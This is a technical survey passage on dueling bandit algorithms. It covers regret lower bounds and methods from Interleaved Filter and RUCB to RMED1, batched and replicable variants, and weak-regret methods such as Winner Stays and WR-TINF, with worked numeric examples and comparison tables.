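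d(0.4, 1/2) = 0.4·log 0.8 + 0.6·log 1.2 ≈ 0.0201 against arm 1, and

d(0.1, 1/2) = 0.1·log 0.2 + 0.9·log 1.8 ≈ 0.368 in the cycle.

| | Against arm 1 | In the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Duels to rule out one arm | log T/0.0201 ≈ 49.7·log T | log T/0.368 ≈ 2.7·log T |
| Strong regret per duel | (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05 | (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1 |
| Cost of ruling out one arm | 2.48·log T | 0.27·log T |
| Cost of ruling out all three | 7.4·log T | 0.8·log T |

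Each duel in the cycle has twice the regret of a duel with arm 1 but provides 18 times as much evidence, so the total regret is about a ninth as large. For a million rounds, the formula gives a total regret of about 103 for duels with arm 1 and 11 for duels in the cycle. Under weak regret, duels with arm 1 are the better choice because they add no regret.

The advantage of the cycle grows as the winner's margin shrinks. If arm 1 won by only 0.01 and the cycle stayed the same, ruling out the losers would add about 75·log T of regret using arm 1 and 0.08·log T using the cycle. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) gives the lower bound as the sum of log T/Δ(1,i) over the losing arms, up to a constant factor. In the cyclic example, that sum is 300·log T at a margin of 0.01. As the margin shrinks further, the sum keeps growing while the true minimum falls towards zero, so no constant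 factor can make the sum a lower bound for every matrix. In their work on weak regret, Saad and colleagues explain that the sum does match the exact bound when the Condorcet winner is every other arm's strongest opponent, which strong transitivity guarantees.

Under the approximation d ≈ 2Δ², comparing arm i with arm j instead of arm 1 reduces loss when Δ(j,i)² is larger than Δ(1,i)·(Δ(1,i) + Δ(1,j)). If the winner beats i and j by equal margins, j must beat i by more than about 1.41 times that margin.

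This may be uncommon in practice. Komiyama and colleagues also tested sets of 16 search rankers from the Microsoft data. The winner was occasionally not the opponent that gave the least loss, but using it anyway raised the loss by less than 1.2% on average.

### A total order does not lower the long-run bound

The proof by Komiyama and colleagues also shows why knowing that the arms have a total order does not reduce C. Suppose the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the learner wants to rule out arm 3. It has to rule out that arm 3 narrowly beats arms 1 and 2, which would make the order 3, 1, 2, 4. Because that is also a total order, knowing that a total order exists does not exclude this possibility.

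Stronger assumptions might help, because the proof does not carry over to them. Suppose arm 1 beats both arm 2 and arm 3 by 0.2, and arm 2 beats arm 3 by 0.05. If arm 2 were slightly ahead of arm 1, strong transitivity would require it to beat arm 3 by at least 0.2. A learner that relies on strong transitivity could therefore also use duels between arms 2 and 3 as evidence that arm 2 is not the winner.

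### Short horizons

The bound C·log T describes the limit as T grows, and it can be badly wrong for short runs. For the arXiv matrix and 1,000 rounds, it gives 20.7 × 6.9 ≈ 143. A learner that picked rankers at random would have a strong regret of 0.06 per round, or 60 in total. The formula exceeds the regret of random choice until about 2,700 rounds.

The limit also leaves out other losses. The learner does not know which opponent rules out each arm with the least loss, and has to use duels to find out. Komiyama and colleagues prove that one of their algorithms reaches the exact constant C, but its guarantee has additional terms, including one that grows like K·log T/log log T. Relative to log T, this term shrinks only as K/log log T. For a million rounds log log T is just 2.6, and it does not reach 10 until T has more than 9,500 digits.

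That algorithm begins by dueling every pair about α·log log T times, where the user chooses α. With α = 3 and a million rounds, each pair duels eight times, for a total of 39,600 duels with 100 arms. In simulations, α = 1 gave too little data to find the opponents that would rule out each arm with the least regret in the four-arm cycle, while α = 10 added noticeable regret with 16 search rankers. A simpler version that usually tests arms against the current favourite had lower regret on every dataset except the cycle, even though its long-run guarantee is weaker.

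The same difficulty arises when the measure is the number of duels needed to identify the winner. Saad and colleagues (2026) show that with many arms and a moderate error allowance, searching for strong opponents can take more duels than confirming that they win.

The result about total orders also holds only in the long run. Chen and Frazier's upper bound on binary strong regret has one term that grows with log T and another that does not depend on T. The second term grows like K² if there is only a Condorcet winner, but like K·log K if there is a total order. With many arms and few rounds, it can be the larger of the two. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, so they do not prove that a total order is necessary for the better rate. Wang and Ding have since proved a bound that grows linearly with K without a total order, as long as no two arms tie.

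## Choosing pairs when both options shown count

Under strong regret, a learner has to put good arms in both places in the duel while still collecting evidence against the others. Methods differ in how they choose opponents and in what they assume about the preference matrix to make that choice safe. The first, from 2009, assumed both strong transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality. By 2015, a method that assumed only that a Condorcet winner exists could match the lower bound on matrices such as arXiv's.

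### Interleaved Filter

Yue and colleagues published Interleaved Filter in the paper that introduced the problem. It explores first and then commits:

1. Pick a random arm as the candidate.
2. Duel the candidate once with each remaining arm, and keep repeating this rotation.
3. Drop any arm that the candidate has clearly beaten. After n duels, a win is clear if the win rate differs from 1/2 by more than √(log(1/δ)/n), where δ = 1/(TK²).
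4. If some arm clearly beats the candidate, drop the candidate. Also drop every arm that is behind in its own duels with the old candidate, however narrowly. The arm that won becomes the new candidate, and all counts restart at zero.
5. When one arm remains, duel it with itself until round T.

Dropping the narrow losers in step 4 is called pruning. It looks reckless, because an arm can fall one win behind by chance. Strong transitivity makes it safe. Suppose arm i has just beaten the candidate j, and arm k is behind j after the same number of duels, n. Pruning k in favour of i is a mistake only if k is better than i. The proof shows that this is unlikely:

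- Arm i's wins over j exceed n/2 by more than √(n·log(1/δ)), and j has won at least n/2 of its duels with k. The two counts therefore add up to more than n + √(n·log(1/δ)).
- If k were better than i, strong transitivity would require k to beat j at least as often as i does. Then j would beat k with probability at most 1 − p(i,j), and the expected sum of the two counts would be at most n.
- By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that 2n duels exceed their expected total by this much is at most exp(−2n·log(1/δ)/(2n)) = δ.

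Without strong transitivity, the second step fails. Suppose the winner beats the candidate with probability 0.51 and another arm beats the candidate with probability 0.9. With ten arms and a million rounds, the other arm replaces the candidate after about 115 duels. By then, the winner has about a 40% chance of being behind the old candidate, in which case pruning would eliminate the winner permanently.

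Strong transitivity also limits the number of candidates. The better an arm is, the more likely it is to beat the current candidate, so each new candidate tends to rank many places above the last. Yue and colleagues analyze the worst case, in which every better arm is equally likely to become the next candidate. In that case, starting from the worst of 500 arms, the method goes through only about eight candidates on average.

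The triangle inequality limits the loss from each match. A match between candidate j and another arm i lasts at most about log T/Δ(1,j)² duels, because by then the best arm has beaten j. If i is much worse than j, each duel adds more loss, but j also eliminates i sooner. If i is only slightly worse, the triangle inequality keeps i's gap to the best arm close to j's. In both cases, the total loss from the match is at most on the order of log T/Δ(1,j).

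When a candidate is replaced, pruning eliminates each arm worse than that candidate with probability at least 1/2, so the expected number of matches is proportional to K. Expected regret is therefore on the order of (K/ε)·log T, where ε is the winner's smallest gap. This matches the worst-case lower bound. Without pruning, the regret bound has an extra factor of log K.

### Beat the Mean and SAVAGE

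Beat the Mean, by Yue and Joachims, compares each arm with the average of the remaining arms rather than with a single candidate. In each round, the arm with the fewest recorded duels faces a randomly chosen remaining arm, so its win rate estimates how well it does against that average. When the highest and lowest win rates are far enough apart, the method removes the arm with the lowest win rate. It also deletes that arm's duels from the other arms' records, so that their win rates reflect only the remaining opponents.

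The method removes only the arm with the lowest win rate because the best arm may not have the highest. Deb and colleagues give an example in which arm 1 beats arm 2 with probability 0.55 and arm 3 with probability 0.80, while arm 2 beats arm 3 with probability 0.95. Arm 2 wins 63.3% of the time against an arm drawn at random from all three, and arm 1 wins only 61.7%, counting a self-duel as half a win. A rule that dropped every arm whose win rate was clearly below the highest would eventually drop arm 1, the best arm. Arm 3 wins 25% of the time, and once it is removed, arm 1 leads arm 2 by 52.5% to 47.5%.

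Yue and Joachims prove a regret bound on the order of γ⁷·(K/ε)·log T, where γ is the constant in relaxed transitivity. When strong transitivity holds, γ is 1 and the bound matches Interleaved Filter's. In simulations with γ = 1, the average regret of both methods grew linearly with the number of arms, but Interleaved Filter's varied much more from run to run because its regret depended on the first candidate.

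The user has to supply γ, and real values can be large. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) needed values of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3 for sets of 16, 32 and 64 search rankers in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*. The factor γ⁷ is about 63,000 for the first set and more than 500 billion for the last, so the bound is almost useless for these problems. The method may return the Borda winner instead of the Condorcet winner if γ is set too low, and it wastes duels if γ is set too high, because its confidence interval widens with γ².

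SAVAGE, which Urvoy and colleagues published in 2013, removed the need for a ranking. Its Condorcet version duels random pairs of remaining arms and drops an arm once another has clearly beaten it. The Condorcet winner beats every other arm more than half the time, so only an unlucky run of results can eliminate it. But the method also duels pairs of losing arms. With 64 arms, only 63 of the 2,016 pairs include the winner. The regret bound grows like K²·log T.

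Assuming only that a Condorcet winner exists fits search data much better than assuming a total order. Zoghi and colleagues found that more than 97% of random subsets of their 64 rankers had a Condorcet winner at every subset size, while the share with a total order fell rapidly as the subsets grew. The result was much less favourable for the 136 Microsoft rankers under informational users, so the 97% figure does not hold generally.

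### Relative Upper Confidence Bound

Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean and SAVAGE all require the horizon T as an input. They explore for too long if the user sets it too high, and may run out of rounds before finding the winner if the user sets it too low. Restarting with ever longer horizons avoids having to choose T but can turn a bound of log T into (log T)².

Relative Upper Confidence Bound, or RUCB, doesn't need T. In round t, it calculates an upper bound for every ordered pair of different arms,

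U(i,j) = (i's win rate against j) + √(α·ln t / n(i,j)),

where n(i,j) is the number of duels between them and α is a constant. It sets U(i,i) to 1/2, then chooses a pair:

1. Arm i could still be the winner if U(i,j) is at least 1/2 for every j. Pick one such arm at random as the first arm, c. If there is none, pick any arm at random.
2. As the challenger, pick the arm j with the highest U(j,c), which is the arm that might beat c by the most.
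3. Duel the two and update the record.

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.8, and B beats C with probability 0.65. After 99 duels, A has won 39 of 56 against B and 23 of 28 against C, and B has won 10 of 15 against C. With α = 0.51, the upper bound on B's probability of beating A in round 100 is 17/56 + √(0.51 × 4.605/56) = 0.304 + 0.205 = 0.508. The table shows how the run continues.

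| Round | U(B,A) | U(C,A) | Possible winners | First arm | Challenger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.508 | 0.468 | A, B | B, at random | A | A wins |
| 101 | 0.501 | 0.469 | A, B | A, at random | B | A wins |
| 102 | 0.495 | 0.469 | A | A | A | coin flip |
| 131 | just over 0.500 | 0.477 | A, B | either | the other | A wins |

In round 100, B's challenger is A because U(A,B), at 0.901, is higher than U(C,B), at 0.729. By round 102, B and C both have upper bounds below 1/2 against A. A's bound against itself is exactly 1/2, so A becomes its own challenger.

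A then duels itself until round 130. B's upper bound rises slowly with ln t and passes 1/2 again in round 131, so A duels B. If A wins, they next duel in round 180. These duels become rarer but never stop, so an unlucky early run against the true winner can't exclude it permanently.

The first choice uses bounds that favour c, and the second uses bounds that favour c's rivals. This makes it easy for an arm to be chosen first but hard for it to be chosen again as its own challenger, so self-duels, which give no information, stay rare until the winner is clear.

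The 2013 analysis gave a bound on the order of K²·log T. In the revised paper of the same title, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014) reduced it to K·log T. The revised algorithm stores an arm that was once the only possible winner and gives it a better chance of being chosen as the first arm. Komiyama and colleagues implemented both versions and found that they performed quite similarly.

In the 2013 experiments, Zoghi and colleagues estimated the preference matrix of their 64 rankers from 4,000 interleaved comparisons per pair, then ran each method 100 times for up to 4.5 million rounds. RUCB's regret was eventually five to ten times lower than SAVAGE's. RUCB also reached higher accuracy in about a fifth of the time, even though SAVAGE was given the horizon.

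### RMED1

RUCB judges each pair separately. RMED1, by Komiyama and colleagues, combines all the evidence against an arm into one score:

I(i) = Σ n(i,j)·d(p̂(i,j), 1/2),

where p̂(i,j) is i's win rate against j and the sum runs over the arms that have won at least half of their duels with i. The function d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that also appears in the lower bound. The score is zero if i leads against everyone. The quantity exp(−I(i)) acts as the likelihood that i is the Condorcet winner.

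After the 101 duels in the example, the scores are:

| Arm | Evidence from A | Evidence from B | Score | exp(−score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 5.1 | – | 5.1 | 0.006 |
| C | 6.3 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 0.0008 |

An arm remains plausible if its score is within log t + f(K) of the lowest score. Komiyama and colleagues set f(K) = 0.3·K^1.01, which gives a limit of 5.5 in round 102, so B is still plausible and C is not. Two more wins for A would raise B's score to 5.8 and exclude B until log t grows enough to raise the limit to 5.8.

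The method first runs one duel between every pair of arms. It then takes each plausible arm in turn and pairs it with the favourite, which is the arm with the lowest score. If the favourite is not ahead of the arm whose turn it is, that arm instead duels whichever arm has the best record against it. When the favourite's own turn comes, it duels itself if it leads against every other arm.

The main term of the regret bound is

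Σ(i ≠ 1) Δ(1,i)·log T / (2·d(p(i,1), 1/2)).

This equals the lower bound whenever duels with the winner rule out every other arm with the least regret. The upper bound also has terms that grow more slowly with T, including one slightly larger than K², which can be the largest term when T is small.

Komiyama and colleagues compared the method with its predecessors on these matrices:

| Dataset | Arms | Origin |
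|---|---|---|
| Six rankers | 6 | clicks on arXiv's search engine |
| Cyclic | 4 | the artificial matrix with a cycle among the losing arms |
| Arithmetic | 8 | p(i,j) = 0.5 + 0.05·(j − i) |
| Sushi | 16 | preferences of 5,000 Japanese users; the winner is mildly fatty tuna |
| Microsoft rankers | 16 and 64 | random subsets with a Condorcet winner |

They averaged results over 1,000 runs on each of the first four datasets and 100 runs on the Microsoft subsets. The competing algorithms were Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean, SAVAGE, RUCB, and two methods that assume hidden utilities (MultiSBM and Sparring). RUCB was the strongest of these, but RMED1's regret was less than half of RUCB's on every dataset except the cyclic one.

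These tests are a fair comparison with RUCB but are less fair to the older methods. Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean both require a total order, which the cyclic, sushi and Microsoft matrices lack. Beat the Mean also ran with γ = 1.2, slightly below the 1.25 required for the adjusted arXiv matrix.

With the small allowance f(K) set to zero, regret after ten million rounds was about 100 times as high for 128 arms as for 16. Setting f(K) to 0.1, 0.3 or 1 times K^1.01 greatly reduced this difference.

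### Double Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling, the idea from 1933, chooses actions by drawing at random from the learner's current beliefs. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, apply it to both places in the duel. For each pair, the learner keeps a beta distribution over the win probability, based on the wins and losses so far. Each round has two steps:

1. Draw a win probability for every pair. Among the arms whose upper confidence bounds still allow the most victories, choose the one that wins the most pairs in this draw.
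2. Draw new probabilities for the duels against that arm. Choose the arm with the highest draw, but leave out arms that have already clearly beaten the first one. The first arm's value against itself is fixed at 1/2.

Because the two draws are independent, a strong arm can be chosen in both and duel itself. The confidence bounds prevent the method from getting stuck on a bad choice. Wu and Liu describe a matrix in which arm 1 beats every other arm with probability 0.501, while arm 2 loses narrowly to arm 1 and always beats the rest. Random draws alone would favour arm 2 for a long time, because it usually appears to win more pairs. The upper bounds exclude it once it has lost clearly enough to arm 1.

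If a Condorcet winner exists and no two arms tie, regret is at most on the order of K·log T + K²·log log T. The second term matters in practice because, with a million rounds and equal constants, it is larger than the first for any problem with six or more arms. The method also works without a Condorcet winner, in which case regret relative to the Copeland winner is bounded by K²·log T.

### Two bandit learners playing each other

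Saha and Gaillard use two ordinary bandit learners that each choose one arm, as in the method for finding a von Neumann winner. The learner whose arm wins the duel gets a loss of 0, and the other gets a loss of 1. The Sparring algorithm used the same idea for arms with hidden utilities, but Saha and Gaillard showed that it gives logarithmic regret whenever a Condorcet winner exists.

The connection between the two kinds of regret takes only a few lines. Suppose the learners choose arms i and j.

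- Their losses always add up to 1.
- If the first learner had chosen the Condorcet winner, arm 1, its expected loss against j would have been 1/2 − Δ(1,j). The second learner's expected loss against i would have been 1/2 − Δ(1,i).
- The two learners' regrets for the round therefore add up to 1 − [1 − Δ(1,i) − Δ(1,j)] = Δ(1,i) + Δ(1,j).

The duel's strong regret is half of that sum, so any guarantee on the learners' expected regret carries over directly to the dueling bandit.

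A standard upper-confidence-bound learner has no such guarantee, because it assumes that each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution. Here, an arm's chance of winning changes whenever the other learner changes its choices. Saha and Gaillard therefore use a bandit algorithm from 2021 that performs well with both fixed and arbitrarily changing losses. A learner receives the loss only for the arm it chose, so the algorithm divides that loss by the probability of choosing the arm, which makes its loss estimates correct on average.

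The expected regret satisfies two bounds:

- With a fixed matrix and a Condorcet winner, it is at most Σ(i ≠ 1) (4·log T + 12)/Δ(1,i) + 4·log T + 1/ε + 1.5·√K + 8.
- For any sequence of preference matrices, the regret relative to any single arm is at most 4·√(KT) + 1.

For a million rounds on the arXiv matrix, the first bound is about 5,700 and the second about 9,800. For 100,000 rounds, they are about 4,900 and 3,100, so the second is tighter for the shorter run. At a million rounds, both are far above the long-run lower bound of 286, although a guarantee that holds for every matrix may overstate the regret on a particular one.

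The gap-based bound improved on earlier guarantees for matrices with only a Condorcet winner. Those guarantees contained either a factor of K² or a term in 1/ε², which grows quickly as contests get closer. When the smallest gap ε is 0.04, replacing 1/ε² with 1/ε reduces that term by a factor of 25. Saha and Gaillard could not remove the extra factor of K with the usual confidence-bound analysis of dueling bandits.

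If someone tampers with the results, the bound increases by only twice the total amount of tampering. In simulations with ten arms, the new method generally had the lowest regret, though Double Thompson Sampling came close in some cases. The new method also did best when the researchers randomly reversed 20% or 40% of the results. Random reversals are milder than deliberate tampering because they shrink every gap by the same factor and leave the winner unchanged.

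Akash and colleagues extended the approach to systems that show several arms at once. The leading term of their regret is 64·log T/Δ(1,i) per losing arm, instead of 4·log T/Δ(1,i). Their method also keeps regret on the order of √(KT) when preferences change arbitrarily.

### What rare updates cost

All the methods described so far can change the pair after every duel, but a large search engine may receive thousands of queries before it can update its choices. In the batched version of the problem, the learner chooses a set of duels in advance, sees all the results together and then plans the next set.

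Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*, use B batches that grow by a factor of T^(1/B). For each batch, their method makes these choices:

1. For each arm, list the remaining arms that it clearly leads. The arm with the longest list becomes the anchor.
2. Each arm on the anchor's list duels only the anchor.
3. Every other arm duels all the remaining arms.
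4. After the batch, drop any arm that has lost beyond reasonable doubt.

The third step protects against a wrong anchor. Suppose arm 2 clearly leads arms 3, 4 and 5, while arm 1, the true winner, has so far clearly beaten only arm 2. If arm 1 dueled only the anchor, its list would never grow and arm 2 would remain the anchor.

The main loss comes when an arm just misses elimination in one batch and has to go through the next, which may contain many more duels than necessary. With T rounds and B batches, this increases the gap-based part of the regret bound by a factor of T^(1/B). For a million rounds, that factor is 100 with three batches, 10 with six and about 2.7 with fourteen. The bound also contains a term of order K²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, that adding batches does not remove.

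About log T batches are enough to keep regret logarithmic in T. No method can use far fewer, because an earlier lower bound shows that regret on the order of K/ε, times powers of log T, requires at least about log T/log log T batches. Using two bandit learners doesn't help, because a bandit algorithm that faces arbitrary losses and updates only B times can have regret on the order of T/B.

In experiments on six real datasets, the batched method with about log T batches performed comparably to RUCB on all but one, a set of 30 Yahoo search rankers. With six more batches, it beat RUCB on every dataset and came close to RMED on all except the Yahoo set. Updating rarely can therefore reduce performance only slightly in practice if the learner gets more than a handful of updates.

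### Making two runs choose the same pairs

Two runs on the same preference matrix normally choose different pairs, because a few different early results change the later choices. This is a problem if the comparisons themselves matter, for instance as training data for a language model or as evidence in an audit.

In October 2026, Deb and colleagues published the first dueling bandit methods designed to prevent it. They call a method ρ-replicable if two runs with the same random seed but independent duel results choose the same ordered pair in every round with probability at least 1 − ρ. This is much stricter than requiring the runs to agree on the winner, which reliable methods usually achieve anyway.

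The new methods build on Beat the Mean by rounding each arm's estimated score to a grid whose position comes from the shared seed. Two estimates x and y on a grid with spacing h round to different values with probability at most |x − y|/h. A wide grid makes the estimates likely to round to the same value but hides small differences between arms, so the learner instead needs more duels to bring the two estimates close together.

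The assumptions are similar to those of the earliest methods, and both versions require the value of T. Let H be the sum of 1/Δ(1,i) over the losing arms.

- With a total order, relaxed transitivity for a known γ and the triangle inequality, expected regret is on the order of γ⁸·K⁴·H/ρ², apart from logarithmic factors.
- With a total order, and with strong transitivity and the triangle inequality for triplets that include the best arm, it is on the order of K²·H/ρ².

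The difference comes from the number of rounded estimates that have to agree. Under relaxed transitivity, the method can drop only one arm at a time and needs up to about K²·log T estimates. Under strong transitivity, the best arm has the highest score, so the method can drop several arms at once and needs only about K·log T estimates. The required number of duels grows with the square of the number of estimates.

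For ten arms and ρ = 0.1, K²/ρ² is 10,000 and K⁴/ρ² is 1,000,000. Methods for ordinary bandits also have a factor of K²/ρ², but nobody has proved that this dependence on K is necessary.

In one experiment, the arms were six ways for a language model to summarise Wikipedia articles: a short or a long version for a five-year-old, a humanities student or an expert. A second copy of the model judged the duels in the role of a humanities student who liked long summaries. With ρ = 0.25, the new method made identical choices throughout in 79.5% of paired runs. A version without rounding did so in 29.0%, and Beat the Mean in none.

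Deb and colleagues tuned the confidence widths in these experiments because the widths in the proofs are far too wide for practical use. In another experiment, with five arms and ρ = 0.2, the tuned methods settled on the best arm within six million rounds. With the widths from the proof for strong transitivity, each arm would need at least 700 million duels before the method could eliminate any arm.

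### Comparing the methods

The table gives the order of the strong regret bounds, where ε is the winner's smallest gap and H is again the sum of 1/Δ(1,i). Bounds without ε or H also depend on the gaps, but the table omits that dependence.

| Method | Assumption | Needs T? | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | Total order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | Yes | (K/ε)·log T |
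| Beat the Mean | Total order, relaxed transitivity with known γ, triangle inequality | Yes | γ⁷·(K/ε)·log T |
| SAVAGE | Condorcet winner | Yes | K²·log T |
| RUCB, 2014 version | Condorcet winner | No | (K/ε²)·log T + K² |
| RMED1 | Condorcet winner | No | H·log T, with the best possible constant on many matrices, plus slower-growing terms |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Condorcet winner, no ties | No | K·log T + K²·log log T |
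| Two bandit learners | Condorcet winner | No | H·log T |
| Two bandit learners | None; regret relative to any single arm | No | √(KT) |
| Batched method, about log T batches | Condorcet winner | Yes | H·log(KT) + K²/ε², up to log factors in the second term |
| Replicable method | Total order, strong transitivity and triangle inequality for triplets with the best arm | Yes | K²·H/ρ², up to log factors |
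| Replicable method | Total order, relaxed transitivity with known γ, triangle inequality | Yes | γ⁸·K⁴·H/ρ², up to log factors |

RMED1 is a good first choice when the preference matrix is fixed and has a Condorcet winner, and updates are frequent. The two-learner method is safer if someone might tamper with the results or if there may be no Condorcet winner.

### Signs that a method is failing

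The user can monitor a learner by counting its duels between different arms, since regret can't be observed directly. Under logarithmic regret, this count should grow by roughly the same amount each time the number of rounds increases tenfold. If the count also grows tenfold, the learner isn't settling on an arm, and its regret may be growing linearly.

One possible cause is that no Condorcet winner exists. RUCB's set of possible winners then becomes empty and stays empty. If three arms form a cycle and each beats the next with probability 2/3, this happens after roughly 320 rounds. RUCB then keeps picking a random first arm and pairing it with an arm that beats it. In RMED1, the lowest score keeps rising, whereas it falls to zero and stays there if a Condorcet winner exists.

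A near-tie between the two best arms also produces many duels, but RUCB then keeps two possible winners instead of none. Duels between these two arms add very little regret, so this pattern is usually harmless.

Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean and SAVAGE give no such signs once they have committed to an arm. Occasional duels with other arms can reveal a mistake and add only a little regret. If Interleaved Filter goes through dozens of candidates before committing in a problem with 500 arms, where about eight would be normal, the preferences probably violate strong transitivity and pruning may already have removed the winner.

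## Choosing pairs when one good option is enough

Under weak regret, a learner can keep the Condorcet winner as one arm of each duel and test challengers as the other without incurring regret. Each of these duels adds evidence, so the learner becomes less likely to switch to a worse arm, and its expected total regret can stay below a fixed limit.

This requires a fixed preference matrix with a Condorcet winner. For preferences that may change arbitrarily, *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) proves a regret bound on the order of √(KT·log K), which grows with T. Regret in that bound is measured against the Borda winner.

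### Winner Stays

Chen and Frazier give each arm a score, which is its number of wins minus its number of losses. Their algorithm, Winner Stays, repeats three steps:

1. Take the arm with the highest score as the incumbent and the arm with the next highest score as the challenger.
2. Duel the two. Add 1 to the score of the arm that wins and subtract 1 from the score of the other.
3. If scores tie, prefer the arms from the previous duel. Otherwise, choose among the tied arms at random.

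Suppose A is the Condorcet winner among four arms. The table shows a possible run, with the scores after each duel.

| Duel | Pair | Result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | B wins | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | B and A | A wins | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | A and B | A wins | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | A and D | D wins | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | A and D | A wins | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
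| 6 | A and D | A wins | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the first duel has any weak regret. The tie-breaking rule groups the duels into matches, each between the same two arms, and the winner of each match then faces an arm that has not yet played. After K − 1 matches, here three, the first pass ends and the second begins.

A's lead now makes it harder to replace. To replace A in the second pass, the first challenger must win five more duels than it loses, and the next two need margins of six and seven. In the third pass, the margins are 9, 10 and 11. A wins a match as soon as it gets one duel ahead. If A beats every other arm with probability 0.6 and starts the pass as incumbent, its chance of losing at least one match is 9.6% in the second pass, 1.8% in the third and 0.4% in the fourth.

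### Why the total loss stays bounded

The winner's score is a random walk that tends upward. Let p be the smallest win probability above 1/2 in the matrix. Each duel that includes the winner raises its score with probability at least p, and the winner can lose a match in pass ℓ only if its score falls to −ℓ. The probability that this ever happens is at most ((1 − p)/p)^ℓ. For p = 0.6, this bound is 67% for the first pass, 30% for the third and 1.7% for the tenth.

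Later passes can take longer. If the incumbent is better than its challenger, a match lasts at most 1/(2p − 1) duels on average, or five for p = 0.6. If the incumbent is worse, the challenger has to overcome the incumbent's accumulated lead, and the bound on the average grows in proportion to K·ℓ. The possible loss in a pass therefore grows about linearly with ℓ, but the probability of any loss shrinks geometrically, so the total expected loss over all passes is finite.

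A total order reduces the number of matches in which the incumbent is worse than the challenger. A better arm that replaces the incumbent tends to rank about halfway up the better arms that remain, so only about log K such matches occur before the best arm takes over. Cycles remove this advantage. Chen and Frazier describe three equal groups of arms in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Many challengers can then beat any incumbent from these groups, and the number of matches with a worse incumbent grows like K.

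The resulting bounds on expected binary weak regret are

- 2p³·K·(log K + 1)/(2p − 1)⁶ + K/(2p − 1)² with a total order
- p·K²/(2p − 1)³ + K/(2p − 1)² with only a Condorcet winner.

The first bound grows more slowly with K, but its sixth power makes it very large when any two arms are close. If the arms have a total order, they also have a Condorcet winner, so both bounds hold and the user can rely on the lower one.

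In a simulation with 50 ordered arms and p = 0.8, Winner Stays found the best arm after about 500 duels, while the first bound is about 5,500. Relative Upper Confidence Bound, which targets strong regret, still had roughly linear weak regret over the period shown. Chen and Frazier also simulated recommendations of 100 Las Vegas restaurants, using Yelp reviews to estimate the tastes of 49 users. Winner Stays again needed about 500 duels.

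The strong-regret version adds a block of self-duels after each pass. The blocks grow by a factor β, which must be below p/(1 − p), so the default of 1.1 requires p above 0.524. Even ignoring the tie between rankers 4 and 6, the smallest gap in the arXiv matrix is 0.01, which makes p 0.51 and requires β below 1.041.

### When an early lead protects the wrong arm

The growing lead also makes a wrong incumbent harder to replace. At the start of the second pass, with 256 arms and p = 0.8, a better challenger may need about 430 duels to replace it. Saad and colleagues observed rare runs with very high regret, in which the Condorcet winner lost early and did not get another chance for a very long time.

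*Dueling Bandit Problems* (Peköz, Ross and Zhang, 2020) introduced an alternative called Beat the Winner, and *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives pseudocode for it. The challengers wait in a queue. The first match goes to the first arm to win one comparison, the second to the first arm to win two, and so on. The loser joins the back of the queue, and the winner faces the next challenger, with both arms starting at zero wins. According to Saad and colleagues, the regret bound is on the order of K² + K/ε⁴, where ε is the Condorcet winner's smallest gap.

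### WR-TINF and the optimal rate

In their 2024 paper, Saad and colleagues reduced this to K/ε for regret measured in gaps. Their method, WR-TINF, adapts the idea of two bandit learners to weak regret. It keeps a probability for each arm and lowers the probabilities of arms that do badly. In each round it works as follows:

1. Draw two provisional arms from these probabilities, without showing them.
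2. If they differ, draw both arms for the duel from the same probabilities.
3. If they are the same, draw the first arm as usual, but draw the second with probabilities proportional to the 2/3 power of the originals.
4. Update the probabilities using the second arm's result.

The 2/3 power increases the probability of choosing unlikely arms. If one of ten arms has a probability of 99% and the others share the remaining 1%, step 3 raises the combined probability of those nine to 8.9%. The learner can so explore more with the second arm while the first is nearly always the most likely arm.

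The bound is a constant times √(K/ε)·√(Σ 1/Δ(1,i)), where the sum runs over the losing arms. It is at most the same constant times K/ε. When the winner's gaps all equal Δ and no other gap is larger, the bound matches the K/Δ lower bound from the same paper. That lower bound applies when there are at least six arms and the run is longer than the order of K/Δ² rounds.

On other matrices, a learner may do better by looking for each arm's strongest opponent. WR-EXP3-IX, the second algorithm in the paper, holds one arm fixed and uses a bandit algorithm to find the opponents that beat it most often. When the arm's losses exceed its wins by a set margin, the algorithm moves on to the next arm. It doubles the margin after each full pass through the arms. The Condorcet winner's wins minus losses tend to grow whichever opponents it meets, so the algorithm eventually stops replacing it.

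The bound for WR-EXP3-IX is on the order of

K·log(K/ε)·Σ(i ≠ 1) Δ(1,i)/Δ(j*(i),i)²,

where j*(i) is arm i's strongest opponent. If the winner has equal gaps over all other arms, this is lower than the WR-TINF bound when each losing arm has an opponent that beats it by more than about √K times the winner's gap, apart from logarithmic factors. Suppose there are 16 arms, the winner's gaps are 0.01, and every losing arm has an opponent that beats it by 0.4. The two bounds are then about 110 for WR-EXP3-IX and 1,550 for WR-TINF, before constant factors. With 100 arms, the winner's gap would have to be below 0.05 for this advantage to be possible, because no gap exceeds 1/2.

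The simulations show how much the omitted constants matter. Saad and colleagues ran each method 20 times on three problems. With 30 ordered arms, a win probability of 0.8 and 10,000 rounds, Winner Stays and WR-EXP3-IX did better than WR-TINF, although WR-TINF has a much lower bound than WR-EXP3-IX there. The other two problems had no total order: the winner beat every arm with probability 0.9, and each losing arm beat about half of the other losing arms with the same probability. WR-TINF came closer to the other two methods with 150 arms and 100,000 rounds, and did better than both with 400 arms and 50,000 rounds.

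### The tree-guided method

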